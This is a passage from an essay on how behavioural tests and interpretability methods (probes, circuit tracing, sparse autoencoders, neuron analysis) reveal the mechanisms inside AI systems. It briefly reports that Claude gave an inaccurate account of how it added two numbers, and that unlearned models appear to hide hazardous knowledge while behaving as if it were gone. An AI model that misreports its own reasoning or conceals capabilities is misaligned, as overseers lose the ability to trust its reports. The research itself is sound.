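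The machine would also have to reply quickly. A reply stored at the far side of the universe would take billions of years to arrive. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, found that allowing for the speed of light reduces the longest test the machine could pass from about 37 seconds to 27. A machine with a radius of one mile that stored a terabit in every cubic centimetre could pass only tests shorter than six seconds.

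The same calculation applies to language models. If a model's weights take up a terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits, a lookup table of that size could cover conversations of about 43 characters. A model that talks sensibly for an hour on subjects the judge chooses cannot be doing so by looking up whole conversations.

That conclusion is secure but narrow in two ways. First, judges don't choose at random from all possible conversations, and many begin with a greeting or a remark about the weather. Stored replies could handle much of this small talk, so a judge has to steer towards unusual subjects, as Turing's examiner did with the winter's day. Second, there are unintelligent mechanisms other than a complete table. Block suggests a hybrid that combines a modest stock of stored conversations with tricks like Eliza's, and it would only have to do as well as an ordinary person who gets bored and misreads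 questions. Shieber accepts that some other argument against the Turing test might succeed where the argument from the table fails.

The size argument also doesn't rule out a lookup table when a test covers a small subject. A phone could store the products of all 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers. For twenty-digit numbers there are about 8 × 10^39 pairs, too many for any table people could build. A tester who suspects a table can therefore often rule it out by making the problems longer.

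Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) uses the lookup table to answer some critics who argue that no computer could ever pass a Turing test. Two people who meet will only ever exchange a finite amount of information, at most 10^20 bits by Aaronson's generous estimate, so a finite table could match either of them. The critics should therefore argue about resources, for example by claiming that every program able to pass needs memory or time that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, as the table's size does. Aaronson saw no compelling evidence for this in 2011, and language models that fit on ordinary computers and converse for hours now count heavily against it.

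### Possibility in principle

Block anticipated the objection about size and estimated that an hour-long test would need about 10^1500 strings. He replied that his argument requires "only that the machine be logically possible", because he was attacking a definition, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute it. We would reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive, even if we had no better one.

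He is right about definitions, and Shieber agrees that the machine is possible in principle. But people who use behavioural tests rarely need a definition. They may claim only that anything in the real universe that passes a long, unrestricted conversational test is intelligent, and a machine that nobody could build does not refute this. McDermott says that Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot defend Turing this way, since Turing never claimed that his test would work in every possible world.

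A behaviourist might instead repair the definition by adding that the system must not need exponentially growing resources. Block answers that this concedes his point, because the new condition concerns what happens inside the system. The condition may also exclude people, since human brains might use methods that work well enough for normal conversations but would eventually need impossible resources for longer ones.

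Shieber accepts that the condition is internal, but shows that a long enough conversation can test it. The inference from the conversation to the mechanism relies on a theory that almost everyone accepts, namely that physics limits how much any machine can store. This inference is a counterexample to the claim that nobody has a theory good enough to support conclusions about a machine's insides.

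Block's machine would threaten even the weak form of the thesis about behaviour, because anyone who opened it would find only a lookup table, however well it talked. In practice, though, any table small enough to build will lack replies to some of what a judge can say in open conversation, and the machine's behaviour will then reveal the table.

### What experiments on a finite machine reveal

Shannon and the computer scientist John McCarthy sketched the table before Block did, in their 1956 preface to *Automata Studies*. In the same book, Moore (1956), in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*, examined more generally what an experimenter can learn about a machine without opening it. He considered machines with a finite number of internal states. Each input moves the machine to a new state or leaves it where it is, and the output depends on the state. The experimenter chooses the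 inputs and sees only the outputs.

Moore proved that no experiment can single out one machine from all possible machines. Whatever the experimenter has recorded, some other machine would have produced the same record but would behave differently later. For example, a box with one button that has printed 0 after each of 1,000 presses may print 0 for ever, or it may be counting the presses and about to print 1.

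A limit on the number of states changes the result. A box that counts 1,000 presses needs more than 1,000 states. A box with at most ten states must return to an earlier state within ten presses, and from then on it can only repeat itself. An experimenter who knows this limit and sees ten zeros in a row can therefore conclude that the box will keep producing zeros. More generally, if two machines start from known states and have at most n states each, any difference in their behaviour will appear in some sequence of fewer than 2n inputs.

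An experimenter who knows how many states a machine has can identify it if the machine can get from any state to any other and no two of its states behave alike. The experiment may be too long to carry out, because there are about 10^16 possible machines with just ten states, two buttons and two outputs.

A box that alternates between two states, both of which print 0, behaves exactly like a box with a single state that prints 0. Moore showed that all machines with the same behaviour share one smallest design, provided each machine can get from any of its states to any other. An experimenter can discover that design, but no experiment will show whether the real box has more states than it needs.

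Language models have a limit of this kind, but it is far too high to help. A model that reads up to 100,000 pieces of text, each from a vocabulary of 100,000, can receive 10^500,000 different full-length inputs. Testers need a much tighter restriction on what the mechanism could be, such as Shieber's limit on storage, which excludes the complete table after a short test.

### Pictures in the head

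Two mechanisms can also produce the same behaviour in different ways without either having superfluous states. In the 1970s, psychologists who accepted the evidence for mental rotation still disagreed about what people were rotating. Stephen Kosslyn thought mental images were in some ways like pictures, while Zenon Pylyshyn thought they were more like descriptions, built from statements such as "the short arm is to the left of the long arm".

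In 1978 the psychologist John Anderson argued that behaviour alone could not settle this. A theory of imagery has to specify both a form of representation and the processes that operate on it, and a change in one can compensate for a change in the other. Let T be a process that turns one picture into another, and let f translate each picture into a description without losing anything. The rival theory can then use this process on descriptions:

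T′(d) = f(T(f⁻¹(d)))

The description theory translates the description d back into a picture, applies T, and translates the result into a description again, so it gives the same answers as the picture theory. It can also predict the same response times if it changes the description in small steps, one for each degree of rotation.

Frederick Hayes-Roth and Pylyshyn replied in 1979 that translating back and forth takes extra work, so a real system that did it might be slower, and the delay could reveal the translation. They also argued that a theory that only copies its rival's predictions doesn't explain why people behave that way. The objection about speed weakens Anderson's result for actual brains and computers, where every operation takes time. It doesn't remove the problem, because a theorist can often find a faster way to imitate the rival or adjust the assumed speed of each step. Anderson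 himself accepted that simplicity or physiological evidence might favour one theory over the other.

Later physiological evidence did not end the dispute. In the 1990s Kosslyn and colleagues reported that forming a mental image activates parts of the visual cortex that are laid out like a map of the visual field. Pylyshyn answered that this activity did not show that people use a picture in their heads to solve problems.

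### From one score to all possible behaviour

Konigsberg calls Anderson's question "the AI evaluation problem in microcosm" and puts the problem in general terms. Let M be the set of all mechanisms and o an output that a tester observes. M(o) is then the set of mechanisms that could have produced o. The tester sees o, but not which member of M(o) was responsible. For a correct answer on a benchmark, M(o) includes:

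- breaking the problem into parts and applying a principle to each;
- matching it to a similar problem from training;
- exploiting a superficial clue, such as the format of a multiple-choice question;
- mixtures of these, and processes that nobody has yet described.

Konigsberg concludes that better benchmarks cannot overcome the difficulty, since any test that observes only inputs and outputs will leave several mechanisms possible. That is true, but the number of mechanisms left depends on how much the tester observes. Any mechanism that could produce everything a system would ever do could also produce the part that a tester has recorded, and therefore the score calculated from it:

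M(score) ⊇ M(errors and response times) ⊇ M(all possible behaviour)

The sign ⊇ means that the set on the left contains the set on the right. Suppose a system gets 90 out of 100 three-digit multiplications right. This rules out blind guessing, but at least four mechanisms could easily produce the score:

- A store of nine-tenths of the products, with guesses for the rest.
- Long multiplication with occasional random slips.
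- Long multiplication with a fault that affects one kind of problem.
- Repeated addition, with occasional random slips.

A tester who gives the same problems again and records each answer and its timing can separate them.

| Mechanism | Which problems it gets wrong | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete store | Mostly the same ones each time, with no arithmetical pattern | About the same for every problem |
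| Long multiplication with random slips | Different ones each time | About the same for every three-digit problem |
| Long multiplication with a fault | The same kind each time | About the same for every three-digit problem |
| Repeated addition | Different ones each time, more often when there are many additions | Longer when there are many additions |

Even this richer record can fit more than one mechanism. A machine might calculate 17 × 20 before or after 17 × 4, with the same errors and delays. McDermott points out that a table can store delays too. In his example, Aunt Bertha would need longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so the programmers would record a time for every character she types.

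No tester can know everything a system would ever do, and even that knowledge would not rule out Moore's superfluous states, Anderson's translations or Block's table. But we can learn little from these three arguments about how much an ordinary test can reveal. When a published score is compatible with both memorising and calculating, the tester has usually recorded too little behaviour, and a better experiment can often help tell them apart.

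### The clock and the pizza

Researchers have compared mechanisms directly in small neural networks trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face. Five hours after nine o'clock it is two o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2. In early 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, had learned to do this with 113 numbers instead of 12. Later that year Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained many small transformers to add with 59 numbers. The networks learned to do it perfectly but did not all use the same method.

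In both methods the network arranges the numbers from 0 to 58 around a circle, about 6.1 degrees apart. To add 10 and 20, a "clock" network adds their angles, 61° and 122°, and gets 183°, which is the position of 30. It does this by multiplying coordinates, using the rule:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

A "pizza" network finds the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers. The midpoint between 10 and 20 lies at an angle of 91.5°, measured at the centre of the circle, and doubling that angle also gives 183°.

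The pizza method is weak when two numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle, as 20 and 50 are. Their halfway point is only 3% of the radius from the centre, compared with 86% for 10 and 20, so its direction is hard to read. The networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings. On a circle where each step is twice as long, for example, 20 and 50 are almost side by side.

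A network's design influenced which method it learned. Transformers use a mechanism called attention to control how much information they take from each part of the input. Networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the clock method, while those that Zhong and colleagues had constrained to give both numbers equal weight tended to learn the pizza method. Some networks used more than one method in parallel.

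A tester who looked only at the final answers would have found no difference between the networks on any of the 3,481 possible pairs of numbers. The networks differed in the scores they gave to the possible answers. In pizza networks, the score of the correct answer depended on how far apart the two numbers were, and in clock networks it hardly did. These scores are part of the networks' behaviour because they determine the probability of each answer, so a tester could have used them to distinguish the networks without examining their internals. But hardly anyone would have thought to compare scores by distance without already knowing about the two methods.

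In 2025 Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued that both methods are versions of one more abstract algorithm, in which each circle narrows down the possible answers and the network combines the results. The calculations that Zhong and colleagues found still stand, but whether two networks use the same mechanism depends on how much detail counts. Similarly, two people who multiply 17 by 24 on paper use the same method even if one writes down the carried digits and the other remembers them.

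### When the difference matters

Someone who only needs a system to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 58 can ignore its mechanism, because a tester can check every pair. Mechanism also matters little when future cases come from the same source as the tested ones. If a hospital tests a diagnostic system on a random sample of its patients and finds it is right 95% of the time, the hospital can expect about the same accuracy for similar patients next month, however the system works.

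The mechanism matters when the cases change. Konigsberg gives the example of a patient whose combination of symptoms does not appear in the medical literature. A system that works out what the symptoms mean together may still reach the right diagnosis, while one that matches patients to earlier cases may miss it, even if both were equally accurate in the hospital's trial.

Engineers who want to alter a system also need to know how it works. If someone removed all but one of the circles from a pizza network, it would perform especially badly on pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the remaining circle, but a clock network would not have this weakness.

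In all these cases, the mechanism matters because it affects what the system will do in some new situation, so new behaviour can eventually show which explanation was right. Block's question about whether a perfect imitator is really intelligent is different, because he describes an imitator that would respond to everything as an intelligent speaker would. Someone who only wants to predict the machine's replies does not need to answer that question.

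## What measurements of a model's internals establish

Researchers told the clock and pizza networks apart by recording their activations and working out what those activations represented. They study larger models in much the same way. They train probes to predict things from the activations, change or remove activations to see how the output responds, and split activations into parts they can name and trace how one part affects another. Each method requires an assumption about how the network stores information. A defender of the strong thesis expects internal evidence to fail because of these assumptions, so it matters how much each result depends on its assumption and whether anyone can check that assumption.

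### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from a model's activations. Suppose someone wants to know whether a model that is working on 17 × 24 has already encoded, halfway through its layers, that the answer is below 500. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give the model thousands of multiplication problems and record the activations of one layer for each.
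2. Label each record "above 500" or "below 500".
3. Train the probe on most of the records. It receives the activations and the labels but not the problems.
4. Test it on the remaining records.

The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

The h's are the activations, and the w's and b are numbers that the probe learns. A positive score means "above 500".

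If a linear probe is right 99% of the time, the layer it reads contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract, but the model may not use that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes how researchers used probes between 2016 and 2019 to catalogue many kinds of information in activations, including parts of speech and sentence length. The survey cautions against concluding too much from the presence of such information.

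A more powerful probe might score 99% on a layer that encodes only the numbers 17 and 24, because it could learn to multiply them itself. Restricting probes to weighted sums largely prevents this, but it assumes that networks store information in a way that weighted sums can read, an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. Researchers argued for years about how powerful a probe should be and, according to Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, never settled the question.

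### Black and white, mine and yours

In the board game Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, they turn the trapped discs over. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of legal moves such as "A4", without giving it the rules or any sign that there was a board. The network learned to predict legal moves, and the researchers wanted to know whether it did so by keeping track of the discs.

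Linear probes trained to classify each square as black, white or empty did poorly and non-linear ones did well, so the network seemed to store the board in some complicated form. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then probed the same network using labels for whether each disc belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

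| Method | Squares correct, at the best layer |
|---|---|
| Guess the most common state of each square at that point in a game | 61.8% |
| Linear probe for black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear probe for black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe for mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

The two sets of labels carry the same information for anyone who knows whose turn it is, but a weighted sum can't convert one into the other. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. A disc is black if m and t are equal and white if they differ. A linear probe that had only these two numbers would calculate:

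score = w₁m + w₂t + b

The probe's scores average b over the two black cases, where m and t are both 1 or both −1, and also over the two white cases. So the probe can't give positive scores to both black cases and negative scores to both white ones.

A researcher who had tried only linear probes for black and white would have concluded, wrongly, that the network encoded the board very roughly. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that information is missing. The successful probe needed a further check, because the network might have encoded the board without using it. Nanda and colleagues turned "yours" into "mine" on a chosen square by adding a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction, v, to the activations x at each layer:

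x′ = x + αv

They did this for 1,000 positions and compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors any illegal moves it included and any legal moves it left out. The network averaged 2.72 errors per position without the change and 0.10 with it. Li and colleagues had obtained similar results with a more complicated method, even for boards that no legal game could produce.

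This is good evidence that the network has a world model of the board and uses it to choose its moves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and found that the models learned similar representations of the board.

But the world model is only part of the mechanism. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct moves in earlier layers than the correct board, which shouldn't happen if the network always computed the board before the legal moves. They suggested that when few squares are empty, the network can compute legal moves in a simpler way. Changing the board representation still changed its late-game predictions, so it seemed to use both the board and the simpler method.

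### Looking for truth

Anyone can check an Othello probe against the known board. Researchers have also probed for whether a model represents a statement as true, which is much harder to define. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on a model's activations, and the probes learned to separate true statements from false ones. Friedman and Duede (2026) recount in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann later found such probes, trained on affirmative statements, failed on negated ones. A probe that could tell "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Spain" might not recognise "Paris is not in Spain" as true.

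Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed an explanation in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They found that the activations for a statement are approximately:

a = μ + τG + τpP

Here μ is the average activation for the statement's topic, and G and P are two directions in the space of activations. τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. A true affirmative statement therefore lies at μ + G + P, and a true negated one at μ + G − P.

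A probe trained only on affirmative statements will learn something close to the direction G + P. Its score for a negated truth is then:

(G + P) · (G − P) = |G|² − |P|²

If G and P are equally long, the score is zero and the probe does no better than chance. If P is longer, the score is negative, and the probe classifies true negated statements as false and false ones as true. A probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements can learn G alone, and Bürger and colleagues found that G also works for new topics.

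The two-dimensional account explains an earlier failure and provides a way to fix it, as a good theory of inner processes should, but this does not establish that G stands for truth. Friedman and Duede point out that most statements labelled true are also reasonable and widely believed by experts, so a probe might track one of those properties instead. Researchers can test this by collecting popular falsehoods and little-known truths and checking how the probe classifies them.

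Their main objection, which is harder to answer, is that a model might either believe a sentence it represents as true or only accept it, and a probe trained on a list of labelled sentences cannot distinguish the two. Philosophers use "accepting" something to mean treating it as settled for the purpose at hand. A lawyer who privately doubts her client may still reason and speak in court as if he were innocent, but she stops when she leaves the courtroom. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one situation to another, whereas acceptances change with what is at stake.

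Friedman and Duede conclude that separating belief from acceptance requires observing the model in many situations, with different evidence and different stakes. Their objection is sound against existing truth probes but weaker against probes in general, because a researcher could record activations in all those situations too. They say only that designing the data would be a research task in itself. A behavioural test in a single situation would also fail to separate belief from acceptance.

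### Removing parts

Researchers often remove a part of a system to find out what that part does. In a neural network, they set some activations to zero, or to their average, and see which abilities suffer. The method depends on the assumption that if the system fails at a task without a part, that part's function is to perform the task.

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this assumption in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in early home computers and games consoles, down to its 3,510 transistors. They treated the three games it ran, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviour. Because engineers designed the chip, how it works was already known, and Jonas and Kording could check whether the standard methods of neuroscience would discover it.

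Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time from a simulated microprocessor and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the rest mattered for only one game. A neuroscientist might have concluded that the transistors needed only for Donkey Kong were specialized for that game, but they carried out simple operations, such as parts of addition, that happened to be indispensable in it. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although they had no special connection with brightness.

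The result suggests that complete access to a system is not enough to understand it. Jonas and Kording had perfect access to the processor, but their methods still produced a misleading picture of it. Friedman and Duede quote the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, who write that "we have perfect internal access to LLMs", but that access may not be enough either.

Part of the trouble was that only three games were tested, so a transistor needed for one arithmetic operation could look like a transistor for Donkey Kong. Testing hundreds of programs chosen to use different operations would have made that mistake much less likely. Removing parts is also crude compared with the Othello experiments, where the researchers changed one square and predicted which moves would follow.

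### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers can make such predictions systematically by writing down an algorithm and testing whether the network's internal states correspond to its steps. For example, replacing 68 with 51 partway through 17 × 24 tests whether the network adds 17 × 20 to 17 × 4. To get the activations for 51, an experimenter runs the network on a second problem, 17 × 53, and copies the ones that supposedly encode 17 × 3. The predicted result, 391, is the answer to neither problem, so the network is unlikely to give it by accident.

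The share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer is the interchange intervention accuracy. When it is high, researchers call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simplified account that gives the right results even under interventions.

To carry out a swap, the experimenter needs a map that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. Most studies train a linear map. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted map can match *any* algorithm to *any* network that solves the task.

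The proof relies on the map being powerful enough to do the algorithm's calculation itself. It assumes that each input produces a different pattern of activations, so the map can identify the input from the pattern and calculate whatever the algorithm would. It also assumes that for every answer, some pattern makes the network give that answer. After a swap, the map can then supply a pattern that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts, so the network appears to follow the algorithm even though the map did the calculation.

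Sutter and colleagues then showed that researchers can train such maps in practice. One of their tasks uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA and uses the result to pick the next name. Sutter and colleagues tried to match this algorithm to Pythia language models of four sizes. The two smallest models never learned the task.

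A powerful non-linear map gave a perfect match even for untrained models with random weights, whereas linear maps came close to a perfect match only for the trained model.

So the test is informative if the experimenter restricts the map, but any restriction assumes something about how networks encode information. This supports the claim that internal evidence requires a theoretical commitment. The evidence can still be useful, because the commitment here is fairly modest and has some support. Linear maps could not match the algorithm to random networks, so a good linear match distinguishes a network that has learned the task from one that hasn't.

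### Features and circuits

Probes and causal abstraction both start from a concept or algorithm that the researcher already has in mind. Another approach lets a program propose the concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations, h, from a large dictionary of directions, d₁, d₂ and so on:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The dictionary may have many times more entries, called features, than the layer has neurons, but training penalises the autoencoder for using many at once, so only a few are active for any given piece of text. A person or another language model then reads the passages on which a feature is most active and gives it a name, such as "Texas". The method assumes that the model combines a few concepts at a time by adding them up, and the names depend on the reader's judgement.

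To see how features work together, researchers trace circuits:

1. They replace some of the network's layers with transcoders, simpler components that learn to turn the same inputs into nearly the same outputs with far fewer active parts.
2. They run this replacement model on a prompt and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer.
3. They discard the weak connections and group similar features, which leaves a diagram that a person can read.
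4. They go back to the original model, change the features in the diagram and check whether its output changes as the diagram predicts.

The last step is essential because a transcoder is trained to reproduce a layer's output and may do so by a different mechanism, just as two whole systems may produce the same behaviour by different mechanisms.

An accurate description of a feature also doesn't establish that the network has learned the concept described. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models and on copies of those models with random weights. They had a language model describe each feature and scored how well the descriptions predicted where the feature would be active. The scores for trained and random networks were similar. A random network's activations still contain information about its input, so a feature can respond to the word "bridge"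 and be described accurately even though the network has learned nothing about bridges.

Interventions give much stronger evidence. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced circuits in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The circuits suggested that, when completing a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas and then combined them with features for capitals to reach "Austin". When the team replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This result would be unexpected if the model had simply memorised a link from Dallas to Austin.

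In their study of addition, Claude used two routes at once to add 36 and 59. One gave an estimate of about 92, and the other determined the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these gave 95. Some of the same features were also active when the model had to work out a publication year from a journal's volume number, without being asked to add. But when asked how it got 95, Claude replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the textbook explanation of addition, which the model presumably learned from text, separately from the method it used.

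Here internal evidence corrected a piece of behavioural evidence, the model's own account of its reasoning. A tester without access to the activations could have looked for signs of the method in the model's mistakes. Forgetting to carry makes a sum ten too low, while a bad estimate of the sum's size could make it ten too low or ten too high. But a model that adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly makes few mistakes, and a tester who hadn't thought of the two routes would have had no reason to look for this pattern.

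The team reported that the method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful diagrams left out part of what the model was doing.

### One network, many explanations

A circuit that passes its tests may not be the only one that would. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, investigated this by choosing networks so small that they could list every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to calculate this from simpler steps:

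- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that gave all the right answers with everything else removed, and found 85. They then assigned a simple logical operation to each neuron in these circuits and kept every assignment that fitted its activations. This left about 536 assignments per circuit on average, or 45,543 explanations in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and tested each by swapping activations. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 different places.

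As Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000, and none of the networks had exactly one.

These numbers overstate the problem for researchers who use stricter tests. The circuit search tested only whether a part could do the job alone, which doesn't show that the full network relied on it. The swapping test is better in this respect, but both algorithms also passed it. "Exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, so few cases could expose a false explanation. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, although the decline levelled off after four functions.

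In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked. Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, so the extent of the problem there is unknown.

Méloux and colleagues consider whether we need a unique explanation. For many purposes, an engineer can reasonably be satisfied with any account that predicts what the network will do and how to change it. Choosing between two circuits has no practical effect if they agree about every input and intervention the engineer cares about, and where they disagree, the engineer can test that case. But a stronger claim, such as that the model made a decision by one particular process and no other, needs more evidence than one successful circuit.

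### Individual neurons in 2026

Researchers also disagree about the basic unit to study. Individual neurons, each of which produces one of the numbers in a layer, would be convenient, but for years they seemed too muddled to interpret. The best-known example, a neuron in an image network, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Sparse autoencoders are largely an attempt to separate these concepts. As recently as August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson assumed in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that each neuron contributes to several features.

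In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, who helped find the original examples, argued that researchers had misread them. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. On this view, a neuron that seems to mix unrelated things has usually expanded from one to another in small steps. For example, a neuron that began by detecting "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

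Other researchers had also been turning to neurons as units of analysis. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation could be described with about as few neurons as autoencoder features, and they traced circuits directly through neurons. In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which examined what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron was active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it made the word "John" more likely. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

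These percentages depend on decisions about what counts as one job, as Cammarata says, and he treats the 90% as a rough indication. A 2023 project that he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models and tools have both changed since then, but a measurement that can go from under 2% to about 90% in three years clearly depends a good deal on theory. Shone and Dunlap's result similarly relies on the J-lens, a tool for reading what a neuron's output means. In the October *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described a modified version that recovers the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. But Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers to see whether the effects were as expected.

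Critics doubt how much the new findings explain. Newsroom America (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford regards the argument in Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, since someone might know what every word in a long legal code means and still not know how a court would decide a case.

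Even if every neuron had a clear label, a person would have more labels to put together in a larger model. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, call neurons sparse because only a small share matters at any moment. In the model they studied, keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's active components made predictions only 2.9% worse. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons for each piece of text, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose about twentyfold while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%.

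Practical tests avoid some of these arguments. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap steered models' behaviour using neurons chosen by their apparent meaning. This worked about as well as methods that require training, but the neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text. They also examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods of making models forget that they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, even though such models fail questions on the subject and so behave as if the knowledge were gone.

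Large laboratories have become less ambitious about explaining models completely. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from reverse-engineering whole networks to problems where it could measure progress. Anthropic's team reported a similar change on December 3, 2026, and now favours work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). One reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so their output gives less evidence of how they reached an answer.

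Anthropic has also trained Claude to translate its internal activity into ordinary language. These translations are easier to read than lists of features, but they can be fluent and still wrong. Claude's incorrect account of how it added 36 and 59 is a reason to check them against the model's behaviour. Lindsey does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence against misbehaving models, but evaluators can use them alongside behavioural tests.

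### Why interpretability needs behaviour

Friedman and Duede took their title from *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, a 2017 paper by John Krakauer and colleagues. By then neuroscientists could record and alter large numbers of brain cells, and Krakauer and colleagues thought many in the field had begun to study circuits without first asking what they were for. They doubted that anyone who examined only an ostrich feather would conclude that flight exists.

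Their best example concerns weakly electric fish, which find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in their own electric fields. When two fish meet, they adjust their fields to avoid interfering with each other. Experimenters had studied this response by applying signals to the whole fish. Researchers who watched the fish hunt realised that signals covering the whole body mostly came from other fish, whereas prey disturbed only a small area. They then applied local signals and discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments would have missed.

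The Othello researchers knew the rules of the game, so they could tell which representation would be useful for predicting legal moves and what should happen if they changed it. Researchers have no comparable rules for testing a claim that a model believes or intends something. When Claude writes a rhyming couplet, for example, it can activate features for a possible last word before it starts the line. Friedman and Duede discuss a case in which the model settled on "hat" but wrote a line that would also suit "cat". The philosopher Iwan Williams takes such cases as a sign that the model isn't committed to a word as a person with an intention would be. Friedman and Duede reply that people often keep a second plan open too. More recordings of the same couplet won't settle this, but it would help to see what the model does when something rules out its first choice or penalises switching to another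 word.

Friedman and Duede want researchers to begin by studying behaviour in many kinds of conversation, with different instructions, tools and earlier messages. They favour severe tests, which a system would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis about it were false. They describe a study in which Jiayi Geng and colleagues asked models for their opinions on topics such as banning single-use plastics, and also had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models debated or read about the subject, both their stated opinions and their choices shifted. Anyone deciding how far to trust a model in a long conversation can use this result without settling whether the model has beliefs.

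Researchers also rely on behaviour to establish that a model uses a representation they have found. They learned that the Othello network used its representation of the board because its moves changed when they altered that representation, and that Claude used the Texas features because its answer changed when they altered those. This reliance fits the weak form of the thesis, which requires internal findings to be checked against behaviour at some point. It doesn't support the strong form, since Claude's correct answer of 95 and its plausible explanation would not have led anyone to the two routes that produced the answer.

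Friedman and Duede hold a weaker form of this view. They expect useful results from studying internals but doubt that these will be the largest part of the story. They also accept that behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another, and would rather make slow progress than assume that it does. But a developer who has to release a model next month can't test every setting, and some that matter most, such as a chance to do serious damage unobserved, are hard to stage convincingly. A measurement of the internals may then be the best available evidence about behaviour that nobody has seen yet.

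## From test scores to claims about ability

Most people who choose, buy or regulate an AI system see its scores on benchmarks but never its activations. A benchmark is a set of test questions with a rule for marking the answers. These people have to judge whether a high score on a reasoning test means that the model can reason.

### Whether intelligence is what the tests test

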